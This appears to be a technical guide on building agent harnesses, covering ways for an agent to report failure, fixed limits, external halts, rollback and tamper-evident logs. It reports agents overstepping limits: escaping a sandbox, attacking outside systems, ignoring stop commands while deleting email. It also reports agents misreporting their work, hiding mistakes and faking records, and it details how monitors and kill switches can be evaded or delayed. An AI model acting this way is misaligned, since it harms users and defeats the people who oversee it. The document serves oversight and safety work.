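For that Qwen model, the researchers set up the harness to detect combinations of events suggesting that the agent was blocked, such as a denied edit followed by a refused permission change. When one appeared, the harness reminded the agent to review what it could still do and gave it a partly completed request for help. On a new set of tasks, the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script then removed the fault, the agent finished 21.8% of the tasks, up from 7.6%.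 Its success on tasks without faults hardly changed.

An easy exit can also lead agents to quit too early. Some of the faults in ImpasseBench clear up after one or two failed calls. With the tool available, agents gave up on such a fault in ten runs without having written any code. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. That loss is modest compared with the reduction in over-persistence, and requiring the agent to retry temporary errors would probably recover some of it.

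### Tasks that only a violation can complete

A broken environment usually blocks the agent in ImpasseBench. In other tasks, the environment works but a rule blocks the agent. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) includes 30 security tests in which the agent can reach the goal only by breaking the stated limits. In one, the agent has to find out whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket. The account can read it only if the agent reassigns the ticket to itself, which the instructions forbid, so the correct result is that the account has no access. But the prompt's instructions were to write only the recovered code to a file, and they didn't cover what to do if there was no code to recover.

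Eight models each attempted every task several times, with and without the limits. With the limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed within scope in 34.4% of its runs, the lowest share, and a model called Trinity did so in 86.7%, the highest. Across all eight models, 558 of the 1,440 runs with limits contained a violation.

An automatic check for the secret code proved 227 of these. A judge model found the other 331, most of them violations in which the agent failed to get the code. An expert who reviewed a sample found that the judge had missed no violations, but that 28% of those it reported were false alarms, so the true total is probably somewhat lower.

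Trinity's score is also hard to interpret because it completed only 12.2% of the tasks when there were no limits, so it may often have been unable to break the rules. More capable models can still follow limits, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in 70.0% of runs despite being more capable than Sonnet 4.6. Writing the limits as a formal document instead of a casual message made no significant difference overall.

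Caldwell and colleagues reasonably regard these violation rates as an upper bound, since most real tasks can be completed legitimately. But a narrow grant will make some tasks impossible, and ScopeBench represents those tasks. In such cases, the enforcement point has to block the violation, and the agent needs another way to end its work.

### Limits on steps, time, money and refusals

Because agents cannot reliably judge when to stop, the harness also needs fixed limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents that loop endlessly because no effective limit covers the part of the program that repeats. Most frameworks offer limits. The OpenAI Agents SDK, for example, raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. But a limit on the main agent does not restrict a sub-agent with its own counter, or a script that restarts the whole run after an error.

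Each type of limit catches something different:

| Limit | What it catches | What it misses | Setting for the supplier comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Repeated calls that make no progress | A long job, or a great deal of reasoning, within one step | 10 turns |
| Time | Tools that hang, and agents that wait indefinitely | A fast agent that does harm in the first minute | 30 minutes |
| Money | Long reasoning and large numbers of sub-agents | Harmful actions that cost almost nothing | $1 of model use |
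| Repeated refusals | Attempts to get around a block | Permitted actions that achieve nothing | 3 refusals, or the same refused call twice |

Agents that used an exceptional amount of reasoning were the main cause of the OpenAI incident, so a step limit alone would have been a poor control. A limit on money or total computation, shared between an agent and any sub-agents, addresses excessive reasoning more directly.

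The refusal limit is the most useful of the four for tasks that can't be done as authorised, because it can take effect early. In ImpasseBench, agents typically had enough evidence by the eighth step, but the step limit was ten times as high. The harness has to distinguish refusals from temporary errors. Retrying makes sense when the mail service times out, but not when the gateway refuses to send to an address outside the grant, because it will refuse again. Claude Code's auto mode already counts blocked actions for much the same reason.

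An agent should be warned before it reaches a limit. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that control robots, reports 69 attempts that reached a budget limit before the agent had given any verdict on its work. When a run ends this way, the user has to work out what the agent completed. The harness can avoid this by warning the agent a few steps before the limit and reserving those steps for a report, as in the 80-step example.

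### An accepted way to report failure

OpenAI lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of the Hugging Face incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. One agent recognised that its task was impossible and that attacking outside systems was out of scope, but continued because its peers were doing so.

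The harness should therefore accept "not possible as authorised" as a normal way to end a task, alongside "complete", "stopped by a limit" and "cancelled". Suppose the third supplier's email contains no quote, only a link to one on its website. The assistant has no web access, so it could submit this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Status | Not possible as authorised |
| Blocker | The third supplier's quote is on a web page, and the grant doesn't allow web access |
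| Evidence | The supplier's message, and the gateway's refusal at 9:06 |
| Attempts | Looked for an attachment, and searched for another message from the same supplier |
| Progress | Two rows complete and checked. No email sent |
| Help needed | The quote as an attachment |
| Resume when | A message with an attachment arrives from this supplier |

Agents fill in some of these fields well. In ImpasseBench, nearly all the requests for help explained the blocker and the help required, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's own progress. The harness should fill in the progress and evidence fields from its records, so that a person who takes over the task knows that no email has gone out.

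The assistant should save the two rows instead of using its one email on a partial comparison, and let the employee choose whether to wait for the third quote or send what there is.

Letting an agent report that a task cannot be done works only if nothing penalises the agent for doing so. If the harness treats that report as an error and restarts the task, the agent will face the same obstacle again. Training can also discourage the agent from stopping if it rewards only completed tasks. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that also reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

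To discourage agents from giving up too soon, the harness can compare the attempts listed in an agent's report with its own log. If the only obstacle was a timeout and the agent never retried, the harness returns the report and the task continues. A valid report goes only to the employee and doesn't extend the grant, so if the assistant requests web access because of instructions in a supplier's email, the employee can still refuse.

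## Halting an agent from outside

Completion conditions and fixed limits end a run automatically. Sometimes a person has to end it sooner because the agent is doing damage or they no longer want the result. That requires a halt, which stops a named component from outside, even if the agent doesn't comply. Typing "stop" into the chat isn't a halt, because it only gives the model more text to process.

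### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety and alignment researcher at Meta, was running an email agent called OpenClaw on a Mac mini. It had worked well on a small test inbox, so she tried it on her real one. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00pm she asked the agent what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she typed "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her as telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when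 she killed all the processes on the machine.

Accounts differ on the damage. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star reports that it trashed or archived hundreds of emails. The Daily Star's account fits the agent's apology, though an agent's description of what it did is not good evidence.

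The screenshot doesn't show why the messages failed. The harness may have held them until the model finished its current run, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Either way, killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model.

A harness can also let a user stop the agent from a phone. Ordinary code checks each incoming message for a stop command before the model receives it, and ends the loop itself. Yue might also have stopped the deletions by removing the agent's access in her Google account settings. OpenClaw would have kept running, but Gmail would have refused its requests once the change took effect.

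### What can be halted

An agent system has at least eight components that somebody can halt. Halting one usually leaves others running:

| Component | Who can halt it | How fast | What continues | What else breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | Whoever runs the model | At the next request, plus any caching delay | Scripts and tool calls that have already started | Other work under the same identifier |
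| Harness loop | The user, or whoever runs the harness | At once, or after the current step | Background commands, and sub-agents that run elsewhere | A change may remain half finished |
| One session | The user | Before the next step | The agent's other sessions and its scheduled jobs | Very little |
| Sub-agents | The harness | Before each one's next step | The parent agent, which may start new ones | The parent may wait for results that never come |
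| Tool gateway | Whoever runs the gateway | At the next call | The model, and calls the gateway has already passed on | Every agent that uses the gateway, unless the block covers only one task |
| Credentials | The user or an administrator | Between a few seconds and the token's expiry | Forwarding rules, shared links and anything else that needs no token | Other tasks that share the credential |
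| Execution environment | The machine's administrator | Within seconds | Requests that outside services have already accepted | Everything else on the machine, and any evidence in its memory |
| Queued jobs | Whoever runs the scheduler | Before the next job starts | Jobs that have already started | Other tasks' jobs, if they share the queue |

The speeds are typical of systems built for halting, so a developer should measure them on the actual system.

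The gateway is the best place to start when halting the office assistant. Every search, read and send passes through it, so one block there stops them all, and a block limited to the supplier comparison doesn't interrupt anyone else's work. Closing the employee's chat window is much less effective. It might end the session, but a sub-agent reading the third quote on another server would continue, and tomorrow's nine o'clock check for a late quote would still run.

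The last resort is to stop the agent's execution environment by killing every process on the machine, as Yue did, or shutting the machine down. This works even when nobody knows what the agent is doing. But in an office, that machine may also be running assistants for twenty other people, and either step loses whatever those assistants and the agent had in memory.

More people should be able to halt an agent than to restart it. An employee should be able to halt their own session without asking the IT department, because a mistaken halt wastes only a few minutes. Only someone who has found out what went wrong should be able to restart the agent.

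The agent must not be able to change the switch that halts it or the monitoring that triggers the switch. Otherwise it could disable the halt, deliberately or by accident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an accidental near miss in which a model whose commands kept hanging tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran. Had it run, it could have killed a monitor running there under the same account.

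### Identifiers for halting one task

A gateway can block a single task only if it can distinguish that task's calls from all others. It can do this using an agent identifier, which names the agent, such as the company's office assistant, and a session identifier, which names one run of that agent. Halting the session stops one employee's supplier comparison, while halting the agent stops the assistant for the whole company.

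Each sub-agent needs its own session identifier and a record of its parent's. The harness should attach both to every model request, tool call and queued job. When somebody halts the parent, the gateway can then use those records to block its sub-agents too. The gateway should also refuse any call without an identifier, because otherwise a script the agent wrote could keep making calls after the halt.

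The model shouldn't choose or edit these values. Trusted software should issue them and bind them to the token, so an agent can't submit its calls under another session's identifier.

Many companies would struggle to halt a particular agent today. According to figures Huang cites, nearly 80% of organisations that deploy autonomous AI can't trace in real time what it is doing or who is responsible, and only 28% can reliably connect an agent's actions to a human sponsor. Those companies may have no quick way to stop one agent without stopping everything.

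### OpenAI's stop for API customers

If a developer builds the office assistant on a commercial model, the company that runs the model may be able to stop its output. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use the company's models through its programming interface (API), describes a monitor that can do this. The monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes, and can stop the conversation if it identifies a potential problem.

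The monitor works asynchronously, which means that the agent doesn't wait for it. Suppose a planted instruction leads the assistant's model to output three calls at once, each forwarding a message to an outside address:

1. At 9:05:00, the harness receives the three calls and puts them in a queue.
2. At 9:05:01, it carries out the first one, and the email leaves.
3. At 9:05:10, the monitor flags the conversation.
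4. At 9:05:11, the harness requests more output from the model and gets an error with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`.

The error doesn't recall the first email or remove the other two calls from the harness's queue. OpenAI says the application should stop dispatching actions for that conversation, keep the relevant records and show the error to whoever is responsible for the task. That person then has to compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

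A harness with ordinary error handling could mishandle this error. Many harnesses retry failed requests automatically, which OpenAI's guide forbids here. Some switch to another company's model after an error, which would restart the blocked work on a model without the same monitor. The error can also arrive partway through a reply, so developers need to distinguish it from a dropped connection.

Automatic stopping depends on how the application sends its requests. It works for the Responses API when the conversation uses persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's own compaction, because the system can then link later requests to the same conversation. Without any of those, requests to the Responses API can trigger an alert but not a stop. The system doesn't monitor requests to the Chat Completions API. A developer could therefore lose automatic stopping by moving an assistant from the Responses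 API to Chat Completions, without the employee noticing any change.

Each alert contains an identifier, which the application uses to look up the affected request and response. Unless the developer has recorded which session each response belonged to, nobody will know which agent to halt. If the alert's `request_paused` field is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but this doesn't confirm that execution has stopped.

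OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work, and it tells developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions. There is no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm can make the user lose the rest of the session.

### Control Room and the 35-second halt

OpenAI has a different system for its own research. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes the September 2026 incident that preceded it. A research model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

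In November, OpenAI introduced a central service for halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives its main figure, which is that model output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code gets a unique identifier from Control Room. If the job involves agents, it must also be linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run.
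2. Each time the job needs model output, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. To halt the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the same identifier. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

The check is in the inference engine because research code is scattered across many teams and changes constantly. Requests can pass through the engine by only a few routes, so OpenAI can check all of them without relying on the research code.

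The 35 seconds come from caching. Checking every request with a central service would create a lot of traffic, so the system can reuse a recent answer for a short time. A recently approved job may therefore continue briefly after somebody halts it. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room also fails closed, meaning that the engines refuse all requests if the service goes down. This prevents a crash from disabling the halt, but it also lets a fault in one service stop every research job. That is the right choice for research and office work. It would be harder to justify for an agent that people depend on from minute to minute, such as one that routes emergency calls, because a sudden stop could be more dangerous than letting the agent keep running.

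CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running after the halt, although it can't get any more output from the model. If an agent has already started a script that uploads files, the script can continue. Control Room covers only OpenAI's internal research, so the office assistant's developer can't use it. According to Raj, the systems that serve OpenAI's customers are more centralised and have their own way to take down a model.

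### How much an agent can do during the delay

Thirty-five seconds is a long time for a group of agents. Suppose the assistant has eight sub-agents, each of which takes one action every two seconds. If n is the number of sub-agents, t the delay in seconds and s the time each action takes, then

actions before the halt takes effect = n × t / s = 8 × 35 / 2 = 140

A single action may also affect many objects. One of OpenClaw's commands in Yue's screenshot searched for up to 20 messages at a time. At 20 messages per action, 140 actions could trash 2,800 of the employee's 4,000 messages.

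The delay before anyone orders a halt can be much longer. OpenAI expects a team that receives an alert about its research systems to pause the activity if it can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. For the same eight sub-agents, the delays compare as follows:

| Delay | Actions taken |
|---|---|
| 1 second, for a block at the gateway | 4 |
| 35 seconds, for Control Room's maximum | 140 |
| 30 minutes, for a team investigating an alert | 7,200 |
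| 2.5 hours, as in the September incident | 36,000 |

Cutting Control Room's delay to zero would prevent 140 actions, while shortening the investigation by one minute would prevent 240. A faster switch is still worth having, but most of the avoidable damage happens while somebody is deciding whether to stop the agent.

The best way to shorten that wait is to separate blocking from investigating. When an alert arrives, software can immediately block the agent from sending, changing or deleting anything, and a person can then spend half an hour checking whether the alert was justified. If the alert was false, the comparison arrives late. The confusion in September arose partly because nobody was sure what the system was meant to do, so the company should decide in advance who may lift the block.

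A narrow grant reduces the damage further. Under the supplier-comparison grant, the gateway would allow at most five searches, three reads and one email, no matter how many actions the sub-agents attempted before the halt. With the standing credential, all 140 actions could succeed.

Halting an agent doesn't help when its first action does the damage. Huang recounts that one of Amazon's coding tools caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment. Even an operator who could halt the tool instantly would probably have been too late. Only narrower permissions, or a required approval before the deletion, could have prevented the outage.

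### The order of a halt

When somebody orders a halt, the first step should be to stop the agent from affecting the outside world. Routine close-down can assume that the harness is working properly and can delete what the agent leaves behind, but a halt should keep that material as evidence and allow for a faulty harness.

Suppose that at 9:06, the employee notices that the assistant is trying to send messages to an address they don't recognise. A single button should start these steps:

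1. Block outward effects. The gateway refuses every call from this session and its sub-agents, including calls already in its queue. Sending, changing and deleting come first if it can't block everything at once.
2. Freeze the scheduler. It holds the session's queued and scheduled jobs without deleting them, because they may reveal what the agent was planning.
3. Withdraw the credentials. The gateway revokes the session's tokens. If other tasks share a token, it cuts this session off from it and leaves the token alone.
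4. Stop the agents. The harness first stops accepting requests for new sub-agents. It then ends the parent's loop, followed by those of the sub-agents, so that the parent can't replace them.
5. Cut off and copy the execution environment. The administrator disconnects it from the network, copies its memory and files to protected storage, and only then shuts it down.
6. Check that the halt worked. A person looks at the mail service's own records for messages sent or changed after 9:06. The gateway's log isn't enough, because it won't contain anything that bypassed the gateway.
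7. Report to the employee. The report lists what the agent had already done, what was still in progress and who can restart the work.

Software can finish the first three steps in seconds, and they should run at the same time if possible. If one fails, the others should still go ahead.

The order changes if the agent can bypass the gateway. Blocking the gateway won't stop a script that has its own copy of the mail password, so the administrator should disconnect the machine and replace the password immediately. Someone in Yue's position, with no gateway and no administrator, should kill the processes before trying to preserve evidence, because losing a copy of the memory is better than losing another few hundred emails.

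Preserving evidence also means not asking the agent to undo its mistake. The agent may overwrite files and messages that an investigator needs, and the employee would have to restore the permissions that the halt has just removed.

### Pausing, stopping and rolling back

After blocking the agent, the company has to decide whether to resume the work, end it or reverse it.

Pausing an agent is a good response to an uncertain alert because it preserves the agent's state, so the work can continue later. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews a long-running agent's whole sequence of actions. If the monitor detects signs that the agent is getting around a constraint, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. The first version interrupted people more often than necessary, and OpenAI has since tuned it. Starting with too many pauses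 was sensible, because a false pause does less harm when the user can resume.

Resuming needs some care, though. Suppose the employee pauses the supplier comparison at 9:06 a.m. and returns at 2 p.m. By then, one supplier may have withdrawn its offer, or the employee may have sent the comparison by hand. The gateway should check the approvals again, issue new tokens and update the agent on what has changed. It should also count the pause toward the grant's time limit, because otherwise a 30-minute grant could still be used days later.

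Stopping ends the session for good. This is safer than pausing if a planted instruction may be in the agent's context, because a resumed agent would still have it. A new session should receive the employee's original request and any results that software has checked, but not the old conversation. The main drawback is unfinished work. If an agent is moving 50 files and stops after the thirtieth, some people may look for files in the old place and others in the new one. The harness should record each change as it happens, so that a person can finish the job or undo it.

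Rolling back means restoring things to how they were before the agent acted. It works well for files with saved versions and for databases with backups. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in the trash for 30 days, so someone whose agent has trashed hundreds of emails can usually get them back, and a list of the affected messages makes this much quicker. Reversing the agent's individual changes is usually better than restoring the whole mailbox to an earlier state, because a full restore would lose any mail that arrived since.

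The agent is a poor source of advice about whether a rollback is possible, so a person should check the backups directly. In the Replit case, the agent also created four thousand fake user records to cover up its deletions, according to Huang. It then falsely told the entrepreneur that nobody could recover the data.

Information that has reached other people can't be rolled back. OpenAI describes an agent working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a pull request (a public proposal to change the code) on GitHub. After finding a better method, the agent spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then opened the pull request. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries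 cited it.

If the office assistant sends one supplier's quote to a rival, the company can ask the rival to delete it and tell the supplier what happened, but it may also have to run the bidding again. This is another reason to block sending before anything else, since the company can't undo a leaked price the way it can often restore a deleted message.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state using a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

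The Act, as passed in 2024, applied these rules to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to their system.

An assistant that compares suppliers' prices would probably not count as high-risk, but it probably would if the company used it to rank job applicants.

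The words "safe state" are the most useful part of the requirement. It would be hard to argue that a button brings the system to a safe state if it ends the chat but leaves sub-agents running, or stops a payment system halfway through a transfer. But the article doesn't specify which components must stop or how quickly. Huang makes the related criticism that the article requires effective oversight without specifying whether people must oversee individual operations or their combined outcome. A developer could let a user stop any single command but not the whole task.

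US lawmakers are also increasingly trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill after security incidents at several large AI companies, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, an August 2026 article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website.

The AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 leading agents, found that some autonomous agents had no documented way to be stopped. On some business platforms, the only documented options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Huang reports that 25 of the 30 disclosed no internal safety evaluations and 23 had no third-party testing, so buyers often can't tell from published material whether a stop button works. Before signing a contract, the buyer should ask the vendor to halt one session while a sub-agent is running and a job is queued, and check what continues.

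## Keeping logs that can explain an incident without hoarding data

Suppose the office assistant sends its comparison on Monday 5 October 2026. Two weeks later, the second supplier cuts its offer to just below the first supplier's confidential price, and the first supplier asks whether the company leaked it. The assistant may not have been involved, since an employee could have mentioned the price on the phone. To find out, an investigator needs records of what the assistant did. But the assistant reads mail, so if the company logs everything, the logs will contain copies of that mail, which the company must also protect.

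### From an investigator's questions to log fields

An investigator needs to know who authorised an action, what the agent saw, what it did, which component acted, and what happened after the agent stopped. Surapani and colleagues add the chain of delegation, which matters if a sub-agent was involved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes of an incident into problems with the system (such as a badly written system prompt), problems with its context (such as a planted instruction) and errors by the agent (such as misreading the request). A log should contain enough information to tell these causes apart.

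For the office assistant, the questions lead to these fields:

| Question | Fields | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised this? | User, task, grant and its version, any approval | The service that issues grants |
| What did the agent see? | The user's request, the prompts, and an identifier for each message it opened | The harness and the gateway |
| What did it do? | Action, object, recipient, quantity, result | The gateway and the mail service |
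| Which component acted? | Agent, session, parent session, and the versions of the model, harness and tools | Identifiers that trusted software issued |
| What happened after the stop? | Who ordered it and when, refused calls, calls already under way | The gateway, the scheduler and the mail service |

Developers often leave the recipient out of their logs. A recent draft standard on agent identity by Kasselman and colleagues lists seven minimum audit fields. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that these include the action but not the arguments that determine its effect. A log with only those fields would show that the assistant sent an email at 9:12 but not who received it, which is what the first supplier needs to know.

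Logs can also record authority badly. In a hypothetical case Zhao wrote for teaching, an agent emails a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log contains the click, but the authorisation server has no grant for that email. Company policy requires one, so the email breaks the policy whatever the user meant by clicking. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly criticises tool histories, which can show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or whether the message included private data.

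Knowing what the agent saw can change how an incident should be fixed. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information about EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft Copilot, whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a user's request or recognised that they weren't one and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. The reasoning is a useful clue, though they note that it doesn't always match the process that produced an action.

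The gateway should also keep logging after a halt, recording each call it refuses from the halted session. Alerts from the model's provider can't replace these logs. OpenAI warns that its misalignment alerts are not a complete audit history, and an alert may not include a reason, for example when the customer has an agreement under which OpenAI retains no data.

### One complete action record

An action record is a log entry for what happened and under which authority. For the email at 9:12, it might look like this:

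| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Record | 14, task T-4471 |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 09:12:04 UTC |
| User | Employee E-207 |
| Authority | Grant G-5190, version 1, row 3 (send one email), valid until 09:30 |
| Basis for the grant | The employee's request at 09:00 and the reviewed template "compare quotes" |
| Component | Comparison sender, session S-882 |
| Parent | Office assistant, session S-880 |
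| Versions | Sender 1.3, harness 5.2, gateway policy 17, no model in this step |
| Action | Send one email without attachments |
| Recipient | Finance manager's address, directory entry D-031 |
| Object | Comparison table, fingerprint 7c1e…a4 |
| Sources | Messages 2,117, 2,530 and 3,886 |
| Quantity | 1 of 1 |
| Token | Identifier K-9034 |
| Decision | The gateway allowed it, with the task still open |
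| Result | The mail service accepted it at 09:12:05 as message M-60218 |
| Content record | C-71946, deletion due 4 November 2026 |
| Chain | Previous hash 09bd…3f, this hash e27a…81 |

This takes up about 1 KB and includes no text from the quotes. It has the token's identifier but not the token itself, because otherwise anyone who could read the log could use the token. The version numbers are useful only if the company keeps each version of the prompts and tool descriptions, but it can store each version once.

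Refused calls need the same record, plus the reason for the refusal. If the assistant had tried to email the second supplier and the gateway had blocked it, the record of that attempt would be one of the most useful entries in the log.

### Why the agent's own summary is not evidence

The assistant's short final report to the employee is much easier to read than a table of identifiers, but such reports leave out most of what an agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports with the tool logs of 5,115 real coding sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that saw only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

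Any summary leaves things out, but summaries are unsafe as records because a reader can't tell when something important is missing. Coverage was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction. As the agent's actions departed from its original plan, its reports also came to resemble that plan more closely. The study can't establish how often reports are false, because its automatic checker was unreliable. In a hand-coded sample, the checker accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a person had rejected.

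Other tests did find false reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) used planted files named after software libraries, so that a program looking for the library ran the planted code instead. The code ran in 62 trials. Agents showed awareness of the risk in 46 of them but mentioned the problem in only 13 final reports. One agent reported that the file had never run, although an independent record showed that it had run 19 times. In another trial, GPT-5.6 Luna deleted the marker that the code had left, so inspecting the final files would also have been misleading.

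Some agents have concealed what they did. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, OpenAI disclosed a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol put instructions into task summaries to hide mistakes from users. A record written by a second model may also be unreliable. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work, which tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. The company should keep the assistant's report as a record of what the assistant wrote, and use other sources to establish what happened.

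### How a hash chain makes tampering visible

The harness's log is a better source than the agent's summary, but somebody could edit it afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same one. Each record's hash covers the record and the hash before it:

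hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the text of record i and ‖ means that the two are joined together. Suppose someone changes the recipient in record 14. Its hash no longer matches h₁₄, and a new h₁₄ would no longer fit record 15. To hide the change, the person has to recompute every hash from record 14 to the end.

That takes only moments for anyone who controls the whole log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that uses such a chain, acknowledges that hashing alone can't stop an attacker from deleting the log or replacing it with a new chain. The system therefore anchors the chain by periodically signing the latest hash or depositing it with a separate trusted service. Changing anything recorded before the last anchor then creates a mismatch.

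The interval between anchors determines how many records someone could replace without detection. If a company's agents write 60,000 records a day, hourly anchoring would leave up to 2,500 records exposed. Anchoring every minute would reduce this to about 42. The office assistant could also anchor after each email, since email records are the ones someone is most likely to want to change.

An outside party should hold the anchor. A log that the operator runs may reveal tampering, but *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that readers still have to trust the operator. The paper uses a blockchain, which seems unnecessary for an office assistant, but it says that timestamping services and public transparency logs can serve a similar purpose. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces the underlying method to Haber and Stornetta's much earlier work on timestamping and notes that Certificate Transparency,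 the public log of website certificates, uses a related structure across the internet.

### What a hash chain cannot show

A hash chain can reveal later tampering with the records it contains, but it can't show that a record was true when the harness wrote it or that the harness recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another tamper-evident design, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

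In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness falsify its own log while it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 logs still passed the hash-chain check. Ordinary faults can also leave a log incomplete. When the model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Because of this and a similar fault, its logs were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5.

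Careful reading doesn't help much in detecting altered logs. The best model that Dai and colleagues tested caught 49% of altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones. A panel of people caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

A second log, kept by software outside the harness, worked far better. It recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that ran and every file that changed. Ordinary code then compared the two logs, treating anything found only in the outside log as an omission and anything found only in the harness's log as a fabrication or a change. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms about fabrication in 84 clean logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

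The researchers made those alterations themselves, and the runs lasted at most seven minutes, so the exact rates may not carry over to long office tasks. Still, the comparison works because a party that writes only one of the logs can't make the two match.

Recording effects as well as text also helps when the harness itself reports something false. In all 11 runs where the harness gave the model a false test result and logged that same result, the record of model traffic contained it too, but the process records showed that the test had failed.

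The gateway already records each of the office assistant's calls, and the mail service records each message, so an investigator can compare both with the assistant's own log. Zhao describes a case in which the agent's signed log lists three emails and the gateway's lists four. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, and the log doesn't show which. If the assistant had been given its own client identifier at the mail service, an investigator could have told the two apart.

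One clear exception disproves a claim such as "a person approved every external email", but proving it requires evidence that no email is missing from the records. If the authorisation server has lost an hour of its log, the investigator should report that they can't tell whether the emails from that hour were approved, because a missing record of approval doesn't prove that nobody approved.

Investigating the supplier's complaint mainly means checking whether the assistant sent anything else. If the gateway and the mail service both show only one message, to the finance manager, and the assistant had no other way to send data, then it didn't send the price to the second supplier. Somebody could still have forwarded the finance manager's copy.

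### Separating action records from content records

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for an initial period that they can extend. This would include the full text of every message the assistant reads. Action records alone are enough to answer most of the first supplier's question, so it makes sense to store them separately from content records, which contain the text and data involved in a step, including prompts, tool results, model outputs and any written reasoning.

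Five methods reduce the risk of keeping content:

| Method | What it prevents | What an investigator may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Exposure of details nobody needs | Anything the software removes by mistake |
| References in place of copies | A second copy of the mailbox | The text, if someone deletes or changes the original |
| Encryption with deletable keys | Reading of stolen or forgotten copies | All the content, once the key is gone |
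| Restricted access | Browsing by colleagues | Some time, while someone approves access |
| Incident holds | Deletion of evidence during an investigation | Nothing, but the data stays longer |

Redaction works best for secrets with a recognisable form, such as passwords, tokens and bank account numbers. Redacting ordinary text is riskier. For example, an instruction that an attacker planted in white text may look like formatting debris, and software that removes it destroys the best evidence of the attack. The company should remove secrets before it stores a record, and redact more heavily only when it shares the record. Ezell and colleagues similarly suggest including redacted logs in an incident report and giving investigators fuller ones on request.

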